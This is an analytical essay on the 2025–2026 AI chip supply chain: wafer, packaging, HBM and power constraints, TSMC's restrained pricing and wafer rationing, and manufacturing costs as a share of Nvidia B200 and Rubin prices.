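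Growth is better evidence than shares. According to Epoch AI's quarterly data, world output of advanced logic wafers rose by about 1.3 million between 2024 and 2025. The four designers increased their use from about 180,000 to 380,000, which took only about 15% of the additional wafers. Their spending on HBM rose by more than $19 billion while the whole market grew by $17 billion, so they took all of the growth and some of other buyers' previous supply. If wafers had been the binding constraint in 2025, it is hard to see why the designers would have left 85% of the new ones to other customers.

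These totals cover the whole year, and conditions had changed by the end of it. VectorShift, a software company that publishes summaries of earnings calls, lists tight capacity in both wafer processing and packaging among the problems from TSMC's October 2025 call. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January, Wei called capacity "very tight" and described converting N5 lines to N3. That conversion also points to a problem with treating 3–5 nm wafers as a single supply. Most of 2025's accelerators used N5 and the newest phones used N3, so a designer moving to N3 could find no capacity there even if N5 had some.

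I think packaging and memory did matter more for most of 2025. I am much less sure about the last few months of the year, when designers were already ordering wafers for 2026.

### Packaging eases and memory tightens

Packaging and memory were not equally short throughout the year. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. As TSMC added capacity, their share fell to 83% in the second quarter and stayed between 84% and 86% for the rest of the year.

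Other designers used some of the remaining 14–17%, and errors in the estimates may account for more, so it was not necessarily idle. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a newer version of the process that replaces the single silicon interposer of CoWoS-S with small silicon bridges inside a cheaper layer so that packages can be larger. Epoch AI notes industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. Packaging could therefore still have been limiting Nvidia's newest GPU when there was spare capacity on average.

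By contrast, the four designers' share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. The share rose partly because newer accelerators carry more HBM. A B300 has more than three times as much as an H100. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in a year, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the HBM market doubled.

American export controls also redirected some supply. Chinese companies bought heavily before the controls took effect at the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million HBM stacks in December alone, which Epoch AI valued at perhaps $1.3–1.7 billion. After that, memory that would have gone to China became available to the American designers, but they were still short of it.

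The 97% figure is less certain than the trend. Epoch AI counts much of Nvidia's year-end inventory as fourth-quarter consumption, including memory that Nvidia had bought but not yet used, so stockpiling ahead of an expected shortage would raise the estimate. But SK Hynix and Micron, both major suppliers, had sold all the HBM they could make that year, which is consistent with the estimate.

### HBM takes wafers from ordinary memory

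HBM and ordinary computer memory are both DRAM and compete for the same wafers, so memory makers can't simply add HBM to what they already produce. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio could approach four with HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026.

HBM needs more silicon partly because each die has thousands of vertical connections running through it, which take up area that could otherwise store data. Each stack also needs a separate control die at the bottom, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had, for illustration, a 98% chance of surviving assembly, an eight-layer stack would work 85% of the time and a twelve-layer stack 78%. Google's and Amazon's next chips are moving from eight-layer stacks to twelve-layer ones. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits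 per second on each connection, a speed that Chiam and colleagues say memory makers struggle to reach with acceptable yields.

The estimates in the same article imply that HBM will make up nearly 9% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026. Because HBM uses three times as much wafer capacity per bit as other DRAM, that share would take more than a fifth of all DRAM wafers. Further growth in HBM therefore noticeably reduces the supply left for phones, PCs and servers.

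This competition changed what memory makers wanted to produce. For example, if a wafer yields either 300 units of ordinary memory or 100 units of HBM at the same processing cost, and ordinary memory sells for $1 a unit, the manufacturer prefers HBM at any price above $3. If it signs a contract to supply HBM at $4 and ordinary memory then rises to $2, a wafer of ordinary memory brings in $600, while a wafer of HBM still brings in $400. The manufacturer will honour the contract, but it has no reason to offer any more HBM at that price.

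In 2026, prices of ordinary DRAM rose so far that, according to Chiam and colleagues, its profit margins approached or passed those on HBM under existing contracts. HBM had previously been more profitable, which gave suppliers a clear reason to expand its production. Accelerator designers who want more HBM will probably have to pay more when they negotiate for 2027, and if they do, ordinary memory will become scarcer still.

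If consumer electronics shipments fell by a quarter, the wafers freed could produce enough HBM to cover 20–27% of 2026 demand. Chiam and colleagues calculate that the memory no longer needed would equal nearly 80% of that demand, counted in bits, but a wafer yields only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM as of ordinary memory. They forecast a smaller fall, of 10–15%, and expect that memory makers have already allowed for it in their plans.

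### 2026: the shortage reaches N3

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues argued that the main bottleneck had moved to silicon itself, both N3 logic and memory. They forecast that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Smartphones and PC processors would use nearly all the rest in 2026, leaving no spare capacity.

This is far higher than the 10–12% that Epoch AI found for 2025, mostly because the two estimates count different things. The 2025 figure is a share of N3 and N5 together, and it includes only accelerators from four companies. The 2026 figure is a share of N3 alone, and it also includes the host processors and network chips that go into AI servers. Counting only accelerators would give a lower share of N3, but the node would be just as full.

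TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) puts TSMC's N3 capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, still short of demand. 정's *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (2026), a Korean report that cites the Taiwanese press, gives 120,000–130,000 at the end of 2025, 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027.

If capacity grows steadily between those dates and then levels off, TSMC will make about 1.8 million N3 wafers in 2026 and 2.4 million in 2027. At the forecast shares, AI would get about 1.1 million of them in 2026 and 2.1 million in 2027. Roughly 600,000 of the extra million would come from new capacity and 400,000 from phones and PCs, which would lose more than half of their N3 wafers in one year. I combined figures from different sources, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the 86% share depends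 heavily on how fast phone makers leave N3. Chiam and colleagues expect many to move to N2, partly because they planned to and partly because they can't get enough N3.

TSMC's revenue figures are consistent with such a shift, though they combine all nodes and some of the change is seasonal. Smartphones' share of revenue fell from 32% in the last quarter of 2025 to 22% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The share from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 55% to 66% over the same period.

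A fall in phone sales could free N3 wafers sooner. Chiam and colleagues saw signs in March that expensive memory would reduce smartphone shipments by more than 10%. Wei had been more confident about phones in January, because TSMC mostly supplies expensive models whose buyers care less about the price of memory. By July he too said price-sensitive consumer markets were under pressure.

TSMC could do little to raise output quickly. Its capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began, and new machines need cleanroom space that it hadn't yet built. In the meantime, it moved some processing steps to other factories and ran its N3 lines hard enough that Chiam and colleagues expected them to exceed nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

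### Packaging becomes tight again

The same March article described CoWoS as tight but easing. TSMC had no reason to build packaging for chips it lacked the wafers to make, and designers could send some of the work elsewhere. Four months later, when an analyst asked about Intel's competing packaging technology, Wei welcomed it, saying that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He added that more packaging from other companies would help TSMC sell wafers.

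That remark strongly suggests that at least some wafers, or some capacity to make them, lacked enough packaging capacity to match. But on the same TSMC call, Wei described plans for three more N3 factories and a large gap between supply and demand.

Packaging and N3 wafers can both limit supply at the same time because different accelerators need different inputs. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. Blackwell needs CoWoS-L packaging, but its GPU dies are made on the N5 family of processes, so packaging could limit Blackwell output while N3 wafers limited Rubin output.

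Even with a single product, a manufacturer that plans well will have little spare capacity at any step. Suppose the earlier example had 60 wafers, enough for 1,800 accelerators, to match its packaging capacity. Adding only wafers or only packaging would not raise output, and losing some of either would cut it. But one more wafer and 30 more packaging slots together would produce 30 more accelerators, each worth $100,000 above cost, or $3 million in total, to a small designer. When capacities match this closely, it makes little sense to call one step the bottleneck, and a small surprise can shift the shortage from one step to the other. TSMC planned its packaging around its expected supply of N3 wafers and then worked to get more wafers than planned from its lines. This may be why packaging fell behind, although Wei did not give a reason.

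Neither shortage had ended by the autumn. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply and that TSMC was adjusting how it divided them among customers. N2 was supposed to take some of the demand from N3. In October TSMC told investors that supply would be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, published by the Korean outlet iNews24.

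A shift in the shortage between wafers and packaging probably affects accelerator prices less than a shift to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC controls most of the advanced capacity for both wafers and packaging, so it stays in a strong position whichever is short. When HBM is short, bargaining power moves to three memory makers.

### Chips or electricity?

Some people in the industry think the supply of computing is limited by buildings, power connections and cooling rather than by chip production. An accelerator is useless without them. If those are the scarce inputs, making more wafers would only put more chips in warehouses, and TSMC's capacity would have little effect on how much computing anyone can buy.

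In January 2026, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC took electricity into account. Wei said he had asked a cloud company the same question, and it replied that it had started work on its power supply five or six years earlier. He said it also told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should not worry about the rest. Wei said TSMC had also looked into the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and had found no problem so far.

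This is second-hand evidence from people with something to gain. A cloud company that wants more chips has a reason to tell its supplier that only chips are missing. Wei seems aware of this. He joked in July that every customer tells him the truth about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because the forecasts add up to more than will happen. TSMC therefore checks the data centres' buildings, locations and racks itself, so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States. *台积电法说会*, 张's account of that month's earnings call on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, quotes Wei as saying that the results were good and that the cloud companies were well prepared.

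TSMC has to justify $60–64 billion of capital spending in 2026 to investors, which gives it a reason to sound confident. But it would also suffer badly if it built factories for chips that nobody could switch on, so I give its checks more weight than its customers' assurances, although it has published no figures from those checks.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a contrary account on the BG2 podcast in late 2025, only a few months before Wei described what cloud companies were telling him. Nadella said Microsoft was short of finished buildings close enough to power, not of chips, and had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. Chiam and colleagues, who make the strongest case for a silicon shortage, also count data centres and power among the major constraints and say that power had held back deployment earlier in the boom.

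Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft could be short of buildings while another company had powered space but no accelerators to put in it. Which input limits the whole industry depends on how many companies are in each position and how easily those with spare chips can rent space from those with spare power.

Inventories are hard to interpret as evidence of which input was short. Nvidia held around 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, but these were probably waiting for permission to go to China, not for electricity. Without them, Nvidia's finished goods in January 2026 were worth about $6.4 billion at cost, a fairly small stock equal to roughly six weeks of its spending on accelerator components. Nvidia's inventory excludes chips it has already sold, however, so it provides little evidence of whether buyers like Microsoft are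 holding uninstalled chips.

High rental prices could also come from a shortage of either chips or power, because both limit the number of GPUs running. Chiam and colleagues asked every small cloud provider they knew for a modest cluster of GPUs and found everything already booked, which would happen in either shortage. The price of new accelerators is more informative. If power were the limit, buyers would have less use for another chip, and designers would have trouble selling all they made at high prices even as rents for installed GPUs rose. If chips are the limit, the prices of new and installed accelerators should both stay high.

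On balance, I think silicon was the broader constraint in 2026, while power limited where companies could put their accelerators and sometimes delayed installation. A company in Microsoft's position would gain nothing from another wafer until its buildings were ready. But as long as other buyers have powered space, they will bid for the chips it can't use, so a shortage at the factory can still set the price.

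## Why does the foundry not charge what the market would bear?

TSMC's customers want many more advanced wafers than it can make, yet most of the price increases reported for 2027 are between 5% and 25%. Memory makers in a similar position have raised prices about fivefold. TSMC probably limits its increases mainly because customers commit to its processes years in advance, and it needs them to commit again. Its wafers therefore cost less than they are worth to accelerator designers, and TSMC has to choose who gets them.

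### What a wafer costs

TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices, so Epoch AI's figure of $20,000 for an N3 wafer in late 2025 is an estimate. SemiAnalysis' figure for wafer shipments implies a similar price, $20,800, but it may not be independent evidence, because analysts sometimes work out wafer volumes from an assumed price. For the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue and the capacity reported by TechNode imply a price of $19,500–21,400. This assumes that the N3 lines ran exactly at capacity and that wafers made up about 85% of TSMC's revenue, as they had two quarters earlier.

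These are averages over many customers and factories. In October Wei said wafer pricing was flexible and depended on the technology and where the wafers were made, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. An N2 wafer probably costs more than an N3 wafer, since TSMC told investors in January that a given amount of N2 capacity was substantially more expensive to build. TSMC doesn't disclose packaging prices either, and recent reports on CoWoS give only a percentage change.

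### The reported increases

TSMC describes its pricing policy in prepared remarks to investors but gives no percentages. The percentages come from press reports, most of which rely on unnamed people in the supply chain.

The fullest account is a July Nikkei Asia report, summarised in TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. It describes a basic increase for 2027 and a premium on orders that exceed a customer's original forecast. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, adds that the premium applies to chips for high-performance computing, which include accelerators. In October, 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) relayed a Korean report of a further increase for the most advanced wafers. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible rise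 in packaging prices, which TSMC had not confirmed.

| Source | What the increase covers | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode, June | N3 | up to 15% | second half of 2026 |
| Nikkei Asia, via TechSpot, July | 7 nm and smaller nodes | 5–10% | from the start of 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia, via Shilov, July | high-performance computing orders above the original volume | a further 10–15% | 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia, via TechSpot, July | 12, 16 and 28 nm | up to 10% | 2027 |
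| 金融界, October | most advanced wafers | a further 6–8% | first quarter of 2027 |
| Tom's Hardware, October | CoWoS packaging | up to 20% | under consideration |

It would be wrong to add all of these increases together. The Korean report's 6–8% comes on top of a 10–20% increase that it describes as already decided, and that earlier increase may be the same as Nikkei's basic rise and premium.

The widely repeated figure of a 20% increase is poor evidence about the price of an N3 wafer. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), published in November, describes notices of increases from 10% to more than 20%, but these come from TSMC and other foundries, and the article doesn't break them down by company or node. It also cites a TrendForce forecast that foundry prices in general will rise 5–20%. TrendForce expects the sharpest increases for 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller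 size that accelerators don't use, and mentions the Chinese foundries Hua Hong and Nexchip among those running close to full capacity.

The pattern of increases suggests that TSMC is charging for more than scarcity. In July Wei said that most older nodes were not in short supply, except those used for products such as power-management chips and sensors. Yet the reported increase for 12, 16 and 28 nm wafers is up to 10%, the same as the basic increase for the advanced nodes in high demand. If TSMC priced by scarcity, it would have raised N3 prices much more than 28 nm prices. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, attributes the increases mainly to the cost of materials, equipment and overseas factories, which affects several nodes at once. Only the premium on additional high-performance orders clearly seems to be a response to the shortage.

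### TSMC's profits are high anyway

TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, has risen by about ten percentage points since 2024.

| Period | TSMC's gross margin |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 56.1% |
| 2025 | 59.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 62.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 66.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 67.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 66.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 65–67% |

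TSMC attributes the gains mostly to lower costs and fuller factories, with some help from exchange rates at the end of 2025. The factories are fuller because of the shortage, and this spreads the cost of the machines over more wafers, so TSMC benefits from strong demand even when it doesn't raise prices. The small fall in the third quarter came from N2, which is expensive to run while production is growing, according to 张's transcript of the October earnings call.

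N3's margin is better evidence of how TSMC sets prices than the company's average margin. In January TSMC expected N3 to reach that average only sometime in 2026. N3, one of the scarcest products in the industry, had therefore been less profitable than the average of TSMC's other wafers, many of which were easier for customers to get. The heavy cost of new machines also lowers a node's margin in its early years. Still, N3's low margin is what one would expect if TSMC sets a node's price early and then changes it slowly, and it is hard to reconcile with charging whatever the market will bear.

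### How much more could TSMC charge?

TSMC has a queue of buyers, so its price must be below the level at which demand would match supply. In July an analyst said that he and his colleagues assumed demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30–50% above supply, and asked whether the gap was larger. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big".

How far prices would have to rise to close the gap depends on how strongly buyers react. If demand exceeds supply by a fraction g, and each 1% increase in price reduces demand by ε%, the market-clearing price P* is related to the current price P by

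$$\frac{P^*}{P} = (1+g)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

If g is 40%, the price would have to almost double with ε at 0.5 and rise nearly fourfold with ε at 0.25. The value of ε is unknown for accelerator designers but probably low, because wafers account for a small part of an accelerator's price and the designers have few alternatives.

The size of the gap, g, is uncertain too. Buyers over-order during a shortage, especially when the price is low, so g is probably smaller than orders indicate. Even so, a gap of 20% with ε at 0.25 would mean a market-clearing price about twice the current one.

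### What memory makers did

In July, a JPMorgan analyst put this question to Wei, suggesting that a leading foundry should be more profitable than a memory maker because it has fewer competitors. Wei replied that TSMC was its customers' partner and did not want to squeeze them out of the market. He said they could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase, and that TSMC aimed for a margin high enough to pay for its expansion. He also joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin.

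The comparison with memory was pointed because Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix had quintupled memory prices since the previous year, according to TechSpot's July article. The 86% figure comes from Wei's remark, and he didn't name the company, so it is weaker evidence than a memory maker's published accounts would be. It is at least arithmetically consistent with the price increase, since a company with a 30% margin that raised its prices fivefold, with no change in costs, would have a margin of 86%. TSMC could reach the same margin from its 67.7% in the second quarter by charging about 2.3 times as much.

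Wei's argument about survival is convincing for some of TSMC's customers. With the defect rate assumed in the earlier yield calculation, an N3 wafer holds about 610 good phone processors of 100 mm², so each uses about $33 of wafer. If wafers cost five times as much, that would rise to $164, a serious problem for a phone maker that already has to pay more for memory. For an accelerator designer, who gets roughly six Rubins from a wafer, the same increase would add about $13,000 to the cost of each. That would hurt profits on a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but it would hardly drive the designer out of business.

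The argument therefore explains why TSMC doesn't raise N3 prices fivefold for everyone, but not why accelerator designers pay close to what phone companies pay for the same node. TSMC knows what each wafer is for and could price it accordingly. The reported premium on extra high-performance orders would be a small step in that direction.

A better explanation starts with how memory and foundry capacity are sold. Ordinary memory is standardised, so a PC maker can buy it from Samsung one quarter and Micron the next without redesigning anything, and neither side loses much by bargaining hard. A chip designed for TSMC's N3 process has to be redesigned before Samsung can make it. TSMC says customers now start working with it at least two to three years before production, and Wei compares choosing a foundry to choosing a partner rather than buying milk from the nearest shop.

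Memory makers offer a useful comparison because they sell both with and without long-term commitments. They sell HBM to a few accelerator designers under long contracts, and have to qualify it for each product. They had no such commitments for ordinary DRAM, and during the 2026 shortage they raised its price much faster, which is how its margins caught up with those on HBM. But a contract may only delay an increase. If HBM prices jump when the 2027 contracts take effect, the timing of negotiations will be a better explanation for the difference than restraint.

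### Why hold back?

TSMC's relationships with its customers are valuable because customers must commit to it again for each new generation of chips. A designer spends years and a great deal of money adapting a chip to a TSMC process before receiving any wafers. By then the designer can't easily switch foundries, so TSMC could demand almost all the profit. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A designer that expected it would invest less or also design for a second foundry. TSMC is already recruiting customers for A14, the node after N2, and plans to produce it in volume from 2028. A very large price increase on N3 in 2026 would come while those customers were deciding how much to rely on TSMC.

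The same restraint can protect TSMC in a downturn. The factories it is building now have to stay busy for many years. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but has said he isn't sure whether there will be a dip along the way. Customers that paid moderate prices during the shortage may be more willing to accept stable prices afterwards. This fits TSMC's stated goal of a gross margin of at least 56% "through the cycle", meaning over good and bad years together. It also fits the small size of Nvidia's discount in 2023, when N5 lines stood partly idle. Memory prices usually fall heavily in a glut, and buyers who have just paid five times as much have no reason to pay more than they must.

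Competition from Intel and Samsung probably also restrains TSMC's prices, though slowly. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) describes a debate over whether TSMC's increases would let Intel raise its own prices. Higher prices at Intel or Samsung would give them more money to improve their processes. According to 金融界, some of TSMC's customers are already looking for another source. Samsung could win some of their orders if it gets the yield of its second-generation 2 nm process above 70%. Wei says changing foundries takes about five years, so TSMC would lose few orders at first if it doubled its prices, but it might struggle to win back any it lost.

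One difficulty with this explanation is that a customer that can't get wafers has as much reason to try Samsung as one that finds them expensive, and the Korean report mentions both problems. If TSMC mainly wanted to keep customers away from rivals, low prices and a long queue would be a poor way to do it. The strategy makes more sense if TSMC is also expanding rapidly, and in October Wei said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

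Antitrust and politics are plausible reasons, but there is little direct evidence for them. TSMC dominates advanced wafers, and its biggest customers are American. It has committed $265 billion to factories in Arizona, with support from federal, state and city governments. A sudden fivefold price increase would anger those customers and draw the attention of officials whose goodwill TSMC needs. But Wei didn't mention regulators or governments when he explained the company's pricing in July, though a company worried about them might not say so.

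A more sceptical reading is that TSMC is raising prices as fast as its negotiations allow and calls the result restraint. The phrase "strategic, not opportunistic", which TSMC used in January and a spokesperson repeated in July, flatters the company and is hard to test. The reported increases also grew during the year. In June, *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, 2026) put the increase at 5–10%, and by October the Korean report implied a total of roughly 17–30% for the most advanced wafers. If prices rose 25% a year and costs didn't change, TSMC would take almost four years to reach the 2.3-fold increase that would match the memory maker's margin. If increases of that size continue into 2028 while the shortage lasts, the sceptical reading will become more plausible. So far, the long queue and the modest margin on N3 favour the view that TSMC is deliberately charging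 less than it could.

### Rationing without the price

When the price is too low to bring demand in line with supply, the foundry has to ration wafers some other way. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers to balance the supply of host processors, GPUs and custom accelerators, all of which use the same advanced nodes. If TSMC auctioned its wafers, the highest bidders would determine that balance.

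TSMC also seems to be getting stricter about which customers get capacity. In November, TechSpot relayed a report from the Chinese site Kuai Keji, based on industry sources, that TSMC now considers a customer's finances and data centre progress when it allocates capacity. It reportedly sets a credit limit for each customer, based on the customer's balance sheet, past defaults and business outlook, and requires cash for any part of an order above the limit. TSMC has not announced the policy.

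Payment in advance would be a significant change, since TSMC's customers currently take about 28 days on average to pay. It protects TSMC if an AI company fails before its chips are finished, and it discourages customers from ordering wafers they don't expect to use. It also works as a price increase for customers with weaker finances. If a company pays six months earlier than usual and raises money at 10% a year, the early payment costs it about 5% of the order's price, while a richer rival within its credit limit pays nothing extra for the same wafer.

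An allocation of wafers is valuable because its holder pays less for them than they are worth. The holder generally can't sell its place in the queue, since a wafer carries one company's design, but it can choose which of its own products to make. TechSpot reports that some Taiwanese chip designers are prepared to drop cheap products if their customers won't share the higher foundry costs, and to use the wafers for more valuable chips instead.

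If AI chips take about 2.1 million N3 wafers in 2027, the rough estimate from the previous section, a 25% increase on a $20,000 wafer would move about $10 billion a year from chip designers to TSMC. If those designers were willing to pay $40,000 a wafer, then even after that increase about $32 billion a year of scarcity rent would go to the companies that hold allocations, or to their customers. Buyers of computing would gain little from TSMC's restraint, since output would not change.

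## How much of the price is manufacturing cost?

A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000–40,000, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. At $35,000, manufacturing accounts for about 18% of the price, including less than 3% for the processor dies.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost | Share of a $35,000 price |
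|---|---|---|
| HBM, 192 GB | $2,900 | 8.3% |
| CoWoS-L packaging | $1,100 | 3.1% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 2.9% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 2.6% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | 1.4% |
| Total | $6,400 | 18.3% |

The die cost follows from Epoch AI's assumptions of a $17,000 wafer price, two dies of about 800 mm² per GPU, and a most likely yield of 60%. At 64 dies per wafer, that gives 38 good dies, enough for 19 GPUs at a die cost of about $895 per GPU.

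Packaging has no published price, so Epoch AI takes TSMC's total revenue from advanced packaging, estimates Nvidia's share, and divides it by expected Blackwell shipments. The cost of failed packages is the least certain item, ranging from $420 to $1,700, because the yield could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. According to gentic.news, Epoch AI estimates that the whole GPU costs $5,700–7,300 to make. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the lowest reported selling price.

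These costs exclude research, software and networking. Nvidia also sells most Blackwells inside larger boards and racks, on which it probably earns lower margins than the roughly 80% that Epoch AI calculates for the chip alone.

Logic dies are a small part of the cost of other accelerators too. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent about $52 billion on accelerator components in 2025, including $7 billion on logic dies. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of this spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic's share stayed at 13–14%.

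### Rubin

Estimates for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, are less complete. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that Nvidia will charge large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin GPU and $5,000 for each Vera, the host processor. A "Superchip" combines two Rubins and one Vera, so it would sell for $115,000. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the cost of the Superchip's parts at $38,902, including $24,297 of memory.

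That is about a third of the price, but the two figures probably don't cover the same things. The parts include 1.5 TB of ordinary memory for the host processor, which costs more than $12,000 at $8 per gigabyte, SemiAnalysis' estimate of what Nvidia paid early in 2026. A $5,000 Vera can't include that memory. Without it, the parts cost about $26,600, or 23% of the price. Manufacturing therefore seems to be a somewhat larger share of Rubin's price than of the B200's, mostly because of memory.

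Morgan Stanley also estimates that a rack of 72 Rubins will cost $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for the previous generation. This is the price a cloud company pays, including Nvidia's profit, though some headlines call it the cost of building a rack. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* puts the memory at $2 million, up 435%. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the GPUs at almost $4 million, up from about $2.5 million. Memory therefore accounts for about $1.6 million of the increase and GPUs for about $1.5 million.

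### What dearer wafers or memory would add

A rise in the price of dies or memory adds slightly more to Nvidia's cost per working GPU than the parts list would indicate, because each failed package wastes the dies and memory in it. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 79% of B200 packages work, so Nvidia pays for roughly 1.26 sets of dies and memory for each GPU it can sell.

The table uses prices of $35,000 for the B200 and $55,000 for Rubin. Rubin's wafer cost is based on the earlier figure of about six GPUs per $20,000 wafer, which probably overstates the cost because those wafers also supply other chips.

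| Change in input price | Accelerator | Added cost | Share of selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers up 15% | B200 | $170 | 0.5% |
| Wafers doubled | B200 | $1,140 | 3% |
| CoWoS up 20% | B200 | $220 | 0.6% |
| HBM doubled | B200 | $3,660 | 10% |
| Wafers up 15% | Rubin | up to $500 | 0.9% |
| HBM tripled, to $53 per GB | Rubin | $10,200 | 19% |

The increases TSMC is reportedly planning would barely raise the price of an accelerator. Even if TSMC doubled the price of a wafer, a B200 would cost only 3% more. The 20% rise in packaging prices that TSMC may be considering would add more to the price of a B200 than a 15% rise in wafer prices.

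Memory is different. The tripling in the last row is a forecast for 2027 by the investment bank Bernstein, which Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the cost on to customers. According to TrendForce, Nvidia may also halve the ordinary memory attached to each Vera to save money and ease shortages, while leaving the HBM on the GPUs unchanged.

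These calculations assume that Nvidia raises its price only by the extra cost. If it instead kept a 75% gross margin, each extra dollar of cost would add four dollars to the price. A 15% rise in wafer prices would then add about $680 to the price of a B200, still only 2%, but a doubling of HBM prices would add about $14,600, or 42%. The effect of memory prices on buyers therefore depends heavily on how Nvidia sets its prices.

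Nvidia has kept only part of that markup. On its November 2025 earnings call, finance chief Colette Kress said Nvidia was trying to hold its margin in the mid-seventies as costs rose (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Nine months later, Nvidia lowered its expectation to 72–73% for the fiscal year that starts in February 2027, according to Moriarty's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (2026).

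If Nvidia raised prices only by as much as its costs rose, a cost increase of about 14% would cut its margin from 75% to 72.5%. Bernstein's forecast for HBM implies a much larger increase in the cost of a Rubin. If that forecast is right, Nvidia would have to raise prices by more than the added cost to meet its margin target. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that rising costs had already led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that year.

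Still, the cost of HBM doesn't explain why accelerators are so expensive in the first place. In Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million*, HBM makes up about $317,000 of a $4 million rack and $1.5 million of the $21 million one, less than 8% in both cases.

### What the rest of the price pays for

Nvidia's current spending on engineering doesn't explain the price either. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia spent about 25% of its revenue on making its products and 8% on all its operating expenses, including research. That left an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

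A profit this large has two main explanations. One is scarcity rent. The other is that buyers would pay extra for Nvidia's design, software and networking even if accelerators were plentiful.

The software is CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Over about two decades, developers have built many tools and ready-made routines on it. They have to adapt code that relies on these, and often tune it again, before it runs well on another company's accelerator. In the *Nvidia Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (November 2025), chief executive Jensen Huang argued that Nvidia was unlike any other accelerator maker because its chips handle every stage of AI work and its libraries also cover science, engineering and graphics. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a GPU that runs many kinds of software is less risky to own if one kind of demand disappears.

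Networking matters because large AI models run on many chips at once, and the chips sit idle while waiting for data. Nvidia's NVLink connects the 72 GPUs in a rack so closely that they can work almost as one machine, and its Ethernet and InfiniBand products connect the racks to each other. VectorShift gives networking revenue of $8.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 162% in a year and about 16% of data centre revenue. The effect on GPU prices could be larger than that figure suggests, because if a better network gets more work out of every GPU, buyers will pay more for the GPU too.

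In 2024, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the gross margin on an H100 at more than 85%. It attributed this margin to Nvidia's lead in performance and total cost of ownership, which includes power and buildings as well as the chip. It said Nvidia led AMD, Intel and the cloud companies' own chips, except Google's TPU.

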